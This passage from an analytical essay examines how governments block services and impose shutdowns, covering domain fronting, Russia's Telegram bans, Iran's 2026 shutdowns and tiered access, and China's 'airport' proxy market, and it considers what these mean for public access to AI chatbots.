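The larger retreat came in 2018 and affected Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal's lead developer, Moxie Marlinspike, described the events in *A letter from Amazon* (2018), published under the name moxie0. Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had blocked Signal for about a year and a half, but it still worked there because it fronted through Google, and none of the four governments would block Google's main site to get rid of Signal. Fronting through Google did not work in Iran because Google interpreted American sanctions law as forbidding it to process fronted requests from the country. In early 2018, campaigners pressed Google to change this, which drew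 its leadership's attention to fronting. A month later, Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that it would end fronting everywhere.

Signal then prepared to hide behind Souq.com, a shopping site owned by Amazon. Signal's code is public, so people at Amazon soon heard of the plan. Amazon wrote that Signal had no permission to use the Souq.com name and threatened to suspend its account immediately. Marlinspike disputed that the plan broke Amazon's terms, since Signal used only its own security certificate, but Amazon was already changing its network to prevent fronting altogether. Amazon pointed out that malware could use the same trick (Bateyko, 2018, *Week in Review*). Tor moved to Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft announced in 2021 that it would end fronting there too, and Fastly, another delivery network, followed in 2024.

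The technique still works wherever a host allows it, but the assumption that hosts would keep letting circumvention tools use their domain names was wrong. A content delivery network earns little from a circumvention group and may lose a whole country's customers if the government blocks the network in response.

### Russia's attempt to block Telegram

In 2017 the messaging app Telegram refused to give Russia's security service the keys to its users' messages. A Moscow court ordered the app blocked on 13 April 2018, and three days later Roskomnadzor, the state communications agency, began blocking its IP addresses. Telegram kept moving to new addresses rented from Amazon and Google, so the agency blocked whole ranges of the two companies' addresses.

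*The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021), based on interviews with 23 Russian engineers, ISP staff, journalists and activists, reports that the agency had blocked 18 million addresses within ten days. One of the engineers found that Telegram was using only 18 of about three million blocked Amazon addresses. People had trouble with YouTube, Google Translate and the notifications that Google sends to phones. The Russian search company Yandex and social network VKontakte were partly or wholly unavailable on 26 and 27 April. The Independent's *Telegram* reports that banks and Gmail were also affected.

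The agency's hotline received more than 46,000 complaints. A property company estimated its losses at about five million roubles after its website had been down for ten days. About 150 organisations filed complaints over the damage. The director of ROCIT, which ran another hotline, said businesses believed that Russian equivalents of the lost services "simply do not exist" or were much worse.

Meanwhile, Telegram remained easy to reach. Many small ISPs ignored the order, and some deceived the agency by sending its monitoring device the expected response while their customers stayed connected. Telegram's Russian audience doubled to 30 million during the ban, according to Fortune (2020).

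Roskomnadzor lifted the ban on 18 June 2020. In a statement reported in TASS's *Russian watchdog lifts blocking of Telegram messenger*, it welcomed Pavel Durov's readiness to fight terrorism and extremism. The communications ministry said that blocking Telegram was technically impossible. The ministry's explanation is more convincing, because Telegram had already deleted almost 5,000 allegedly terrorist chats and channels by June 2017, before the ban began. Officials also needed the app. Coronavirus task forces in many regions published their daily updates on it, as NDTV reported, and several state agencies had reportedly asked to use it legally.

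The collateral damage made Roskomnadzor unblock millions of addresses, but its ban on Telegram lasted more than two years. The ban seems to have ended mainly because it was not keeping people off the app.

### When a block is worth its cost

These cases suggest a simple decision rule. Let *V* be the value to the state of keeping people off a service, *D* the collateral damage and *E* the cost of enforcement. The state blocks when

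*V* > *D* + *E*

*V* depends on how well the block works. *D* includes only losses that matter to the government, such as a factory's lost orders or anger among the government's own supporters. A critic's loss of a news source is part of *V*, because the block is meant to cause it.

In an example with invented numbers, two million people work with a foreign office suite whose built-in chatbot the censor cannot block separately. Each would lose $40 of output a month without the suite, so blocking it would cost $80 million a month. Keeping the public away from the chatbot is worth $60 million a month to the state. Then a domestic company releases a similar suite that suits three-quarters of the users, who would lose only $8 a month by switching. Blocking the foreign suite would now cost $32 million a month, which is less than the block is worth to the state.

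| Per month | Before the substitute | After the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the block (*V*) | $60m | $60m |
| Loss to users who can switch | None can | 1.5m × $8 = $12m |
| Loss to users who cannot | 2m × $40 = $80m | 0.5m × $40 = $20m |
| Enforcement (*E*) | $5m | $5m |
| Total cost (*D* + *E*) | $85m | $37m |
| Decision | Leave it alone | Block |

The state objects to the chatbot equally in both columns. With these numbers, blocking becomes worthwhile once about 39% of users can switch to the domestic suite. The state would no longer gain from blocking if more than 38% of the people it wants to stop could get around the block, because *V* would fall below $37 million, or if the domestic suite fell so far behind that switching cost each user more than about $23 a month.

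A better filter can have the same effect as a substitute. If the censor learns to block the chatbot without blocking the rest of the suite, *D* almost disappears, and the state blocks it even in the first column.

Russia has since gained both. The centrally controlled filtering boxes it introduced after 2018 can block one app without blocking millions of addresses. In March 2025 the technology company VK, which owns VKontakte, created a rival messenger, MAX. The authorities then stopped calls on Telegram, slowed the app nationwide in February 2026 and made it unusable without a VPN from April. Telegram had almost 96 million users in Russia. *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) concludes that foreign platforms remain unblocked only where Russia has no viable alternative. MAX supports this conclusion only in part. Many Russians distrust VK, so the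 state's promotion of MAX had only moderate success, but the authorities blocked Telegram anyway. Better filters may have mattered as much as having a substitute.

The second block drew anger even from the Kremlin's long-standing supporters, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2026). In June, advertisers were increasing their Telegram budgets, according to CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026), which suggests they still expected a large audience there. A government can evidently misjudge the effects of a block, or care more about control than about lost output.

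### AI inside clouds, search engines and office software

Many companies reach Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's models through the large clouds that also run their databases and websites. Blocking an entire cloud would repeat the damage of April 2018. That risk gives the models only limited protection, because a cloud company usually gives its model service a separate server name, which a censor can block while leaving the databases running.

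An AI model built into a larger product is harder to block on its own. A filter can block the Gemini app, but the AI-written summaries above Google's ordinary search results arrive as part of the search page, so a censor using network filtering alone can't remove them without blocking the search engine too. Google needs no other company's permission to do this, whereas Signal depended on its hosts. Fifield and colleagues recommended a similar approach, in which an important website reserves a hidden path for circumvention traffic and serves it alongside its normal pages.

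The protection depends on the company keeping the feature on. A government unwilling to block a search engine can ask its owner to turn off the AI summaries in that country. This does the state almost no harm, and the owner may agree in order to protect its other business there. A list of approved services removes the protection altogether, because any service not on the list is blocked by default.

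Bundling a chatbot with other services can also get it blocked. China's 2014 block covered all of Google's services, so it also covers Gemini, which launched later. Russia blocks Facebook and has increasingly restricted WhatsApp, and users who lose either app also lose any assistant built into it. A small independent provider might have stayed unnoticed for longer. Bundling therefore helps a chatbot when the state needs and still tolerates its parent company, but that can change quickly, as it did for Telegram.

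### Domestic models as substitutes

Capable Chinese models can make it easier for China to keep blocking Google, although they did not cause the block, which began eight years before ChatGPT was released. Fifield and colleagues argued that China was able to block Twitter and Facebook partly because it had replacements for them, and models such as DeepSeek and Qwen may now replace foreign ones for coding and office work. Programmers forced the reopening of GitHub because they needed it, but those who are satisfied with a Chinese model have less reason to complain about losing a foreign one. The pressure could return if foreign models pulled far ahead in work that Chinese companies value.

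Russia has weaker models of its own, and its government has backed away from a formal ban. In March 2026 the digital ministry proposed rules that would let it ban or restrict ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Osborn, Reuters). By June, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko was ruling out any ban on foreign models, according to Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026), which also cited a technology executive's fear that restrictions would slow businesses down. The law that took effect on 1 September is narrower than the spring draft. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes the domestic supply of large models as thin and links to a report about Russian businesses turning to Chinese ones.

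This fits the decision rule, but there are other explanations. The law firm Denuo (2026) attributes the removal of the ban to a presidential council on civil law, which objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. The ban would also have changed little for ordinary users, so the state could drop it without giving them any new access. According to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, the most popular foreign models were already unavailable from Russian addresses, and people typically used them through VPNs.

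For sensitive sectors, the final draft instead let organisations that already used foreign AI keep it until 2032 if they stored and processed all the data in Russia, according to Kodachigov's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026) in the newspaper Izvestia. Such terms let a government keep the economic benefit of a foreign model without giving the public access to it. They do not help dissidents, who cannot substitute a domestic model that refuses political questions.

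## Shutdowns and lists of approved services

A government can disconnect the whole country and restore access only to an allowlist of approved services it needs, rather than hunt for proxies. Disguising traffic then does little good, because the censor drops everything it has not approved, including traffic it can't identify.

Iran cut most of its roughly 90 million people off from the internet twice in 2026. By late May, they had been offline for more than 110 of the year's first 147 days, according to heise's *Welcome back!*.

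### Closing the border while the country keeps running

A shutdown also threatens the state's own banks, hospitals and ministries. Iran protects them with the National Information Network, a domestic network of sites and services hosted inside the country. Almost all foreign traffic passes through a gateway run by one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) explains that TIC's routers silently discard packets that cross the border during a shutdown. Packets between two Iranian computers can travel without crossing that gateway.

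The two researchers counted the Iranian machines that answered scans from abroad. Between 7 and 16 January the number fell by 98.7% on state telecoms networks, 95.5% on commercial ISPs' networks and 94.4% on mobile networks. Such similar falls at separately run companies suggest that connections were cut centrally, at the gateway. ElKat's monopoly on Kyrgyzstan's international traffic similarly put it all through one gateway, though a single gateway is also useful for everyday filtering.

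Iran has also changed how it shuts down the internet. In 2019 it withdrew many of its routes, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach an address, and the share of its address blocks with a public route fell from 85.1% to 54.7%. In 2026 nearly all of these routes stayed in place, so monitors that tracked only routes detected almost nothing wrong. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), a joint report by a digital rights project and several network monitors, argues that keeping the routes let the state restore access to chosen services later.

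### Iran's two shutdowns

Protests began on 28 December 2025 and grew sharply on 8 January. That evening, foreign traffic fell to almost nothing in just over two hours. The authorities also shut down the domestic network, which they had spent more than a decade developing and which could run without the outside world. They cut text messages, mobile phones, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards that officials use.

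Text messages and domestic services began returning around 15 January, and Google Search returned on the 18th. Most networks reconnected on 27 January. Estimates of the shutdown's length therefore differ. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) counts about ten days of total blackout, while Freedom House counts 20 days.

The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted about 88 days. This time the domestic network stayed up, but traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level, according to Cloudflare's *Iran Internet partially restored May 2026* (2026). In mid-April it was still 2% to 3% of normal, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's international internet traffic remains near zero despite slight uptick* (2026).

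| Period in 2026 | Foreign traffic, compared with normal | Domestic network | Ways for the public to reach a foreign chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–17 January | Near zero | Down at first | Satellite |
| 18–26 January | Near zero, with brief returns | Coming back | Satellite; a few proxies |
| 27 January–27 February | About 25%, rising to 59% by 12 February | Up | ChatGPT directly; others through a VPN |
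| 28 February–25 May | Under 1%, later 2–3% | Up | Satellite, a paid exemption or the black market |
| 26–28 May | About 40%, rising to 60% | Up | A slow, unstable ordinary connection or VPN |

Counts of connected machines make the recovery look better than it was. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that in late May the monitoring group NetBlocks put Iran's connectivity at 86% of its earlier level, while the network analysis firm Kentik put traffic at about 40%. People's devices were connected but could send and receive little. Scans were even more misleading, detecting about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines after each reopening as before the shutdowns. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka showed that most of these machines did not exist and that equipment at the gateway had forged their replies.

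### What still got through

At the lowest point of the spring shutdown, about 10,000 Iranian machines remained visible from abroad, roughly 1% of the usual number. Most of those that stayed visible belonged to mobile operators' core systems, hosting companies and the state backbone. Some were outside the gateway all along. ArvanCloud, an Iranian content delivery network, stayed visible because about 98% of the routes to it led to its data centres abroad.

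Aceto and colleagues conclude that no circumvention tool that relies on an ordinary Iranian connection could work during the January blackout. Filterwatch's joint report is slightly less absolute, because users reported minor successes with a few proxies. Tor's Snowflake also failed in the spring. According to Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), which raises money for one of Snowflake's servers, Iran allowed access to only a few foreign endpoints in April, too few for the tool to work.

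Psiphon had a record of more than 9.5 million users in Iran on 30 January, more than one in ten Iranians. As the shutdown grew, half of its traffic passed through volunteers in the Iranian diaspora. Most networks had reconnected three days before the record, although Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) places it at the peak of the restrictions. The figure is therefore evidence of enormous demand once international access is partly restored, but it does not show that Psiphon can work during a complete shutdown.

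Under an allowlist, users have to find a machine that the state has exempted. Some skilled users set up proxies on approved addresses inside Iran and sent foreign traffic through them. Others bought "configurations", connection profiles that reached the open internet by routes the buyers knew little about. Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users for *The price of access* and found that configurations sold for 4 to 7 million rials per gigabyte (roughly $3 to $5 at January's exchange rate), compared with about 100,000 rials for circumvention before the war. For someone who only wanted to use a chatbot, which needs little data, finding a trustworthy seller was probably harder than paying.

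Satellite links avoid the gateway. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, connects a small dish to satellites. Civil rights organisations have helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into Iran since 2022, or one for every 1,800 people. Owning one is illegal and can lead to arrest. During the war, sellers asked as much as $2,000 for equipment that cost about $550 in neighbouring countries.

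Starlink became free for Iranian users in January, but the government jammed it from about 11 January. Some areas lost up to 80% of packets at times, a rate at which most applications would become very slow or stop working. Other areas had milder interference or none. Filterwatch's joint report found that shared terminals still connected thousands of people, so Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) overstates the effect when it describes Starlink as cut off for ordinary Iranians.

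Apps that pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth also became popular. They can spread news through a crowd, but nobody in the crowd can reach a hosted model unless one of the phones has an outside connection.

### Access by permission

Some Iranians stayed online because the state had exempted them personally. Officials, state media and others the state trusts have "white SIM cards", which connect them to the global internet without filtering. Access seems to depend partly on political obedience. The Telegram channel Jamaran, which is linked to the office of Ayatollah Khomeini's grandson Hassan, resumed posting on 13 January, the day Hassan publicly condemned the protests.

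Merchants received a more limited exemption. From 15 January they could go online at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce if they showed a business card, registered their device's IP address and signed a promise not to misuse the privilege. The connection worked only in designated parts of the building, according to Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026).

Internet Pro turned such exemptions into a product. The country's largest mobile operator, MCI, began selling it on 25 February, three days before the second shutdown, as Saremifar (2026), in *The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran*, reports. Businesses had complained to a representative of the Supreme National Security Council about their losses in earlier outages. To obtain the service, a customer generally had to:

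1. qualify, for example with a business licence or a commercial card;
2. prove that their national ID matched the owner of the SIM card;
3. accept written responsibility for how they used the connection;
4. connect from an assigned IP address, often a fixed one, so that the authorities could trace their activity.

By May, operators also appear to have been selling a version to ordinary people. Saremifar calls this the filtered internet that everyone had before the war, sold back to them under their own names. The services a subscriber could reach depended on their category. Three business users told Filterwatch in April that WhatsApp worked but Telegram did not, and academics could get YouTube (*From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty*, 2026).

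The fivefold price that Freedom House reported does not include the activation fee. Each additional gigabyte cost about 40,000 tomans (a toman is ten rials), compared with 8,000 for ordinary internet, according to ABC 17 News. A 50-gigabyte package cost 2 million tomans plus 2.8 million for activation, or 96,000 per gigabyte, twelve times the ordinary price.

For a dissident, the registration matters more than the cost, because it let the operator identify any Internet Pro subscriber who visited a foreign chatbot's site, even though the operator could not read what they asked.

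### Whether the cost shortened the shutdowns

Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the cost of the January blackout at 5 trillion tomans a day. The secretary of the country's Internet Business Association estimated that businesses had lost more than 400 trillion rials ($288 million), according to *Iran Is Still Offline*. At that exchange rate, the minister's figure is $36 million a day. The fact-checking site Factnameh estimated that the spring shutdown cost about $40 million a day, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). Over 88 days, that would be $3.5 billion.

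*A Month of Iran's Internet* argues that cost forced the government to start reopening in January, because online businesses could survive only about 20 days without a connection. The timing and the choice of services restored first fit that explanation, but Filterwatch's joint report also lists domestic unrest and diplomatic condemnation as pressures. By then, the government had also violently put down the protests. Thousands of people were killed that month, according to SBS (2026), and the state may have had less to fear from letting people talk to each other.

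The spring shutdown is stronger evidence against the idea that cost keeps shutdowns short. It lasted more than four times the 20 days that online businesses could supposedly survive, and continued for about seven weeks after the 40 days of fighting. It ended while negotiators seemed close to a more permanent truce. A special committee set up by President Masoud Pezeshkian voted nine to two on 25 May to restore access. The next day the judiciary's news agency announced a court order suspending the committee's authority, but the reconnection went ahead.

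Economic harm probably helped the committee's case. In a national survey that the president's office published two days after the vote, 47.5% of respondents reported damage to business or income, and only 8.2% wanted to keep the restrictions as they were, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). But economic harm seems to have influenced what the government reopened more than when it did so. Internet Pro may even have prolonged the shutdown, because Iran could reduce the damage by exempting merchants while keeping almost everyone else offline.

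### Russia's list

Russia's shutdowns have mostly affected mobile internet, one region at a time. They became regular in May 2025 and averaged about 2,000 a month by the end of that year, according to Carnegie Politika (2025). The official reason is that Ukrainian drones navigate by mobile towers.

In August 2025 Russia's digital ministry and the mobile operators agreed on a list of services to keep working during a shutdown, such as taxi apps, delivery services and online marketplaces. They also exempted the machine-to-machine connections that cash machines use, as Meduza's *Russia prepares 'white list' of essential services to keep online* (2025) reported. In September the minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that the ministry chose sites by popularity and would update the list weekly, according to Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites* (2025).

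Popularity alone does not determine which services are on the list, since Google was unreachable under it in Belgorod. The state has also used the list to promote its own media and platforms. It includes the state-backed messenger MAX, and in April 2026 the ministry added the channel of the propagandist Vladimir Solovyov and the encyclopedia Ruviki, along with supermarkets, clinics and a pizza chain, according to Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov's channel to white list of sites* (2026).

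These restrictions began as an emergency measure and are now routine in much of Russia. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports that only 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia ran without restrictions in July 2026. The VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, some affecting several operators or regions at once. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that wired connections often stayed up, though Amnezia expects the restrictions to spread to them.

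Russians have therefore lost much less than Iranians did. Someone whose phone loses its connection at a demonstration can often still use a VPN on their home connection. Some disruptions only slow mobile data, until nothing but basic text pages will load. A chatbot may still work then if its provider is reachable.

### AI services on the lists

The clearest case of an AI service on a national allowlist is a foreign service, ChatGPT, in Iran. In late January 2026, Iran let the public reach it while Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X remained blocked. Filterwatch groups ChatGPT with GitHub as a developer tool and describes the list as a compromise that revived the digital economy but kept social media under control. The exemption only lifted Iran's own block, so OpenAI could still refuse users there. It came after the most violent weeks of the protests, and the second shutdown presumably ended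 it a month later.

Google Search returned even earlier. In the spring Iranians could use it over the domestic network, though IODA reports that it led only to content available inside Iran. Any AI feature built into the search page could have returned with it, but a search engine limited to domestic sites is a poor source of news about a crackdown.

A domestic assistant is more likely to stay reachable because it needs no foreign connection. It would have been useless in the first days of the January shutdown, when Iran's own network was down, but could have worked throughout the spring. Other domestic services gained users during that time. The messaging app Bale reported a 159% increase, to 28.7 million users, though Filterwatch (2026) considers such figures inflated and attributes the move to domestic services to a lack of alternatives.

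Kohanets reports in *Russian Belgorod, Rostov Switch to "Whitelist" Mobile Internet, Allow Only Kremlin-Approved Sites* that Yandex's services kept working in Russia's Belgorod and Rostov regions during mobile internet restrictions. Yandex also makes the YandexGPT models, so people could plausibly reach its assistant too, but this is not certain, because a list of approved services can include a company's maps and taxis and leave out its chatbot. Even if the assistant was reachable, YandexGPT often refuses questions about Russian political figures, and the Russian police can act against its operator.

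Most people in a full shutdown therefore lose foreign chatbots when a protest is at its largest. Satellite terminals and models that run offline can fill part of the gap, but people need to have them beforehand. In January, Iranians had only about two hours between the first fall in traffic and the blackout.

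## Who gets past blocks, how, and at what price

Total shutdowns are rare, and in ordinary times people in China can usually find a tool that gets past the Great Firewall, but few bother. Only 3% to 5% of urban residents report using a VPN, according to Roberts (2017) in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Whether a working tool matters therefore depends on how much people want the blocked content and what they will put up with to get it.

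### A free tool that many students ignored

To measure this demand, Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. In November 2015 the two economists recruited 1,807 undergraduates for a study of young people's beliefs, without mentioning circumvention. Of these, 331 already used a circumvention tool. The economists randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups:

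| Group | Students | Free tool for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The tool, one of the best on the market, normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. For the first two months of the encouragement, students received newsletters about blocked news sites. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. The tool's servers recorded which foreign sites the students visited.

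Only 55% of the access-only group activated the tool, despite repeated reminders, while 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated their subscription within a week. Regular users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites, and this did not change over time.

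The quizzes changed what students read, but the newsletters had little effect. While the payments lasted, students who had activated the tool read the *New York Times* for 5.6 minutes a week. Over the following year, the encouraged group still averaged 3.4 more minutes a week than the access-only group, even counting students who never activated the tool. By comparison, paying subscribers in the United States spent only 12.9 minutes a week on the newspaper's site. When the free period ended, about 23% of the encouraged group paid to continue, at a discounted $4.50 a month.

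Reading foreign news changed the students' opinions. Those who had a circumvention tool and were encouraged to read foreign news rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, than students who had only the tool or no tool. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to report joining protests.

Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. They doubt that fear was the main obstacle, because $2.50 would hardly have overcome it. The students also knew that the tool logged their activity, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it to visit pornographic sites. This argument is persuasive for these students at that time, but Chen and Yang had described the tool as a secure service that many businesses used. People who have to find a tool on their own,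 or whom the police already watch, may be much more afraid.

The American Economic Association quotes Yang's practical advice to opponents of censorship: "We need to tell people where to look."

### Censorship as friction

Roberts divides China's censorship methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment, which the government directs mainly at journalists, activists and others with large audiences. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to get, as the Great Firewall does. Flooding buries information under distractions, including about 448 million social media posts a year that government workers write under false names.

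Most people encounter friction, which Roberts compares to a tax. A firewall with holes can still work well, because the internet offers so much else to read that even a small inconvenience puts people off. Her argument can be written as a simple condition. A person gets around a block when

*B* > *m* + *h* + *r*

where *B* is the value to that person of what is blocked, *m* is the price of a tool, *h* is the trouble of finding it and keeping it working, and *r* is the risk, meaning the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Chen and Yang reduced *m* to zero and *h* to almost nothing, and 45% of the access-only students still did not think it worthwhile.

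A 2015 survey of urban residents supports this account. According to a summary of Roberts's book *Censored*, only 5% had ever got past the firewall. Most of the others said they had no reason to, did not know how or found it inconvenient, and few mentioned fear.

Friction also deters some groups more than others. People who get past the firewall tend to be younger, richer and better educated than those who do not, and are more likely to know English. Among Chen and Yang's recruits, 22% of students at the more prestigious university already had a circumvention tool, compared with 3.4% at the less prestigious one. This gap suits the government because it separates a sceptical minority from the wider public that the minority would need to persuade. The minority is also small enough to watch, so activists can take little reassurance from the absence of fear in a general survey.

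### When Instagram disappeared overnight

A sudden block can raise *B* for millions of people at once. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, the day after police used tear gas on protesters in Hong Kong. Roberts and William Hobbs used the location tags on Instagram posts to follow users in mainland China. The number posting each day fell by almost half, but 53% kept posting, which they could do only with a circumvention tool. Roberts and Hobbs estimated that 8 to 16 million people continued to use the app. One VPN rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China within a day.

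Once people had a VPN, they could also open sites that China had blocked for years, which Hobbs and Roberts call a gateway effect. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. Most of the new users had not come for politics, and nearly 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But by their second day they mentioned Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users did. Blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, received about 160,000 extra views on the first day.

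The finding conflicts less than it seems to with Chen and Yang's, whose access-only students had a tool for 18 months and hardly read any foreign news. Even if all the extra Wikipedia views came from the mainland, there was only one extra view for every 50 to 100 people who stayed on Instagram. A small share of a very large group can be politically important but would barely show up among 313 students. The Instagram users had also chosen to get a tool themselves, and a major protest was under way nearby.

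Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and punishment is unlikely. The effect is therefore a poor guide to chatbots in China, where OpenAI never offered ChatGPT, so few people were used to using it, and where there are domestic substitutes. In a country where millions already use ChatGPT, many of them might well learn to use a VPN after an overnight ban. A government could avoid this by slowing the service gradually, as China did with Google for years before blocking the company's services completely.

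### The airport market

Many people in China now get past the firewall by paying small local businesses known as airports. The name probably comes from the paper plane in the logo of Shadowsocks, the proxy protocol that many of them use, and it also serves as a code word on platforms that filter terms like "VPN". For *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026), Habib, Wu and colleagues surveyed users, searched for airports and bought subscriptions to 35 of them.

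A customer usually goes through these steps:

1. They find an airport through a search engine, a friend or an advertising channel on Telegram.
2. They register on its website with an email address or phone number, and pay, usually through the Chinese payment services Alipay or WeChat Pay.
3. They paste a link from the airport into a separate app, which downloads a list of servers, typically several dozen.
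4. The app connects to an entry server, which passes the traffic to an exit server abroad.

About 92% of the entry servers were in mainland China, while nearly all the exits were outside it, most often in Hong Kong, the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. The customer therefore usually connects to a server inside the country, and the airport carries the traffic across the border. Operators say they rent private international lines to avoid congestion on the public ones. The researchers could not confirm this, but their speed tests were consistent with it. Over a week in April 2025, they downloaded a file every hour from Cloudflare, which the firewall did not block. The median speed was 132 megabits per second through an airport and 64 without one. In the slowest hour of the day, the medians were 72 and 7. Some airports were nearly unusable, though, and 15% of all measurements were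 below 1 megabit per second.

The survey ran from October 2024 to January 2025 and received 1,667 valid responses. Respondents could name several tools. 55% used airports and 55% ran their own proxies, with some doing both. People who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month, while those who used only their own proxy paid $4.60. Stability was the most common reason for choosing a tool, ahead of speed and cost.

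A trusted group posted the survey behind these percentages on X, on Telegram and in a forum for people who work on circumvention, and Habib and colleagues acknowledge that respondents were probably more skilled and motivated than most people who get past the firewall. The large share running their own proxies also suggests this. The researchers do not expect this bias to have favoured airports, and it may even have understated their popularity, because less skilled users are less able to set up a server. The survey does not show how many people in China use any tool. ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China's VPN Crackdown* (2026) reports that it has become harder for average users to get VPNs and for outsiders to estimate how many people still get past the firewall.

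The size of the market is also uncertain. The team found 3,431 working airport websites, 758 of them through Telegram and most of the rest by scanning the web. It calls this a minimum because its search must have missed some. But one operator may run several sites in case the authorities block one, and people in the circumvention community estimate that there are several hundred operators.

### Reaching ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

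Airports advertise access to ChatGPT alongside Netflix, and some charge extra for servers that can reach it. In August 2025, Habib and colleagues tested 15 airports that were still running and eight well-known circumvention tools. The firewall blocked five of the eight tools: Psiphon, NordVPN, ProtonVPN, ExpressVPN and Orbot, an app that uses Tor. It did not block Lantern, Mullvad or nthLink.

| Service | Airports that reached it (of 15) | Other working tools that reached it (of 3) |
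|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | 3 |
| Claude | 13 | 3 |
| Gemini | 10 | 1 |
| Netflix | 6 | 0 |

Among tools that worked at all, airports had no clear advantage for ChatGPT or Claude, but they did better with Gemini and streaming services. The test loaded web pages from a machine in Beijing and looked for signs that the service was available at the exit server's location. It did not try to create an account, pay for a subscription or ask a question. A user who can load the page may still fail the provider's phone or identity check, which is one reason some people buy access from a relay that resells AI accounts. Many customers also share each exit server's address, and 35 survey respondents complained that websites treated them as bots and blocked them or made them solve puzzles.

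A quarter of monthly plans cost $2.56 or less, and a typical plan at that price includes 150 gigabytes, far more than a person would typically use on a chatbot.

### Airports that censor

Many airports block websites themselves. Habib and colleagues tried 368 likely sensitive sites through the same 15 airports, and 198 were blocked by at least one airport. Only two airports blocked none of the sites. Twelve airports blocked sites linked to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Nine blocked news outlets, including five that blocked China Digital Times, which publishes leaked censorship orders, and four that blocked Radio Free Asia. Three blocked the Tor Project's site.

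The researchers suggest that some operators block content because they share the government's views. One drew heavy criticism for suspending customers who visited sites he considered unpatriotic. Other operators may hope that the police will leave them alone if they block the most provocative content. Airports also block some Chinese sites, probably to hide the addresses of their exit servers from those sites.

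A chatbot may get around this kind of filter. Because the conversation is encrypted, blocking Radio Free Asia does not stop a customer from asking ChatGPT about a story that Radio Free Asia covered. How much the customer learns depends on the model, and the operator can still block the chatbot completely.

### What cheap access costs in safety

Alipay and WeChat Pay accounts are tied to real identities, and the government monitors both services. Some operators disguise their income, including one that presented its payment page as a liquor and tobacco shop's. This may protect the operator, but the payment still appears under the customer's name. Because of this risk, Habib and colleagues bought their own subscriptions with the credentials of someone who was neither a citizen nor a resident of China.

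Customers usually don't know who runs their airport. Like a VPN company, the operator can monitor their traffic, and some operators log every attempt to open a forbidden site, with the time and the rule it broke. Anyone who obtains such a log could use it to identify people interested in Falun Gong. This information can leak even if the operator doesn't cooperate with the police. Two free software packages run 95% of the airport websites the team found, and hackers have repeatedly stolen customer data from sites built with one of them.

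The authorities regularly shut airports down and have prosecuted operators, while other operators take their customers' money and disappear. Annual plans are cheaper but riskier, so some customers pay monthly or keep several subscriptions. For someone organising a protest, losing the connection in the week of the protest could be worse than paying for a spare subscription all year.

People who run their own proxy on a rented foreign server don't have to rely on an unknown operator, though the rental company still has their payment details. Running a proxy also takes skill, and one in five people who did so complained about configuration. Free tools leave no payment record, but many depend on public funding, and the firewall blocked two of the best known, Psiphon and Orbot, in the 2025 test.

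### Who is left out

Habib and colleagues think that everyday use of services such as Netflix and ChatGPT is one of the main reasons people buy airport subscriptions, and that access to political content may be a side effect. This helps dissidents because ordinary customers keep hundreds of operators in business, so when the police close one airport, another is available. A subscription also reveals little about its owner's politics if most other customers want films or help with programming. If foreign chatbots become more useful, more people will have a reason to pay, and the market may grow.

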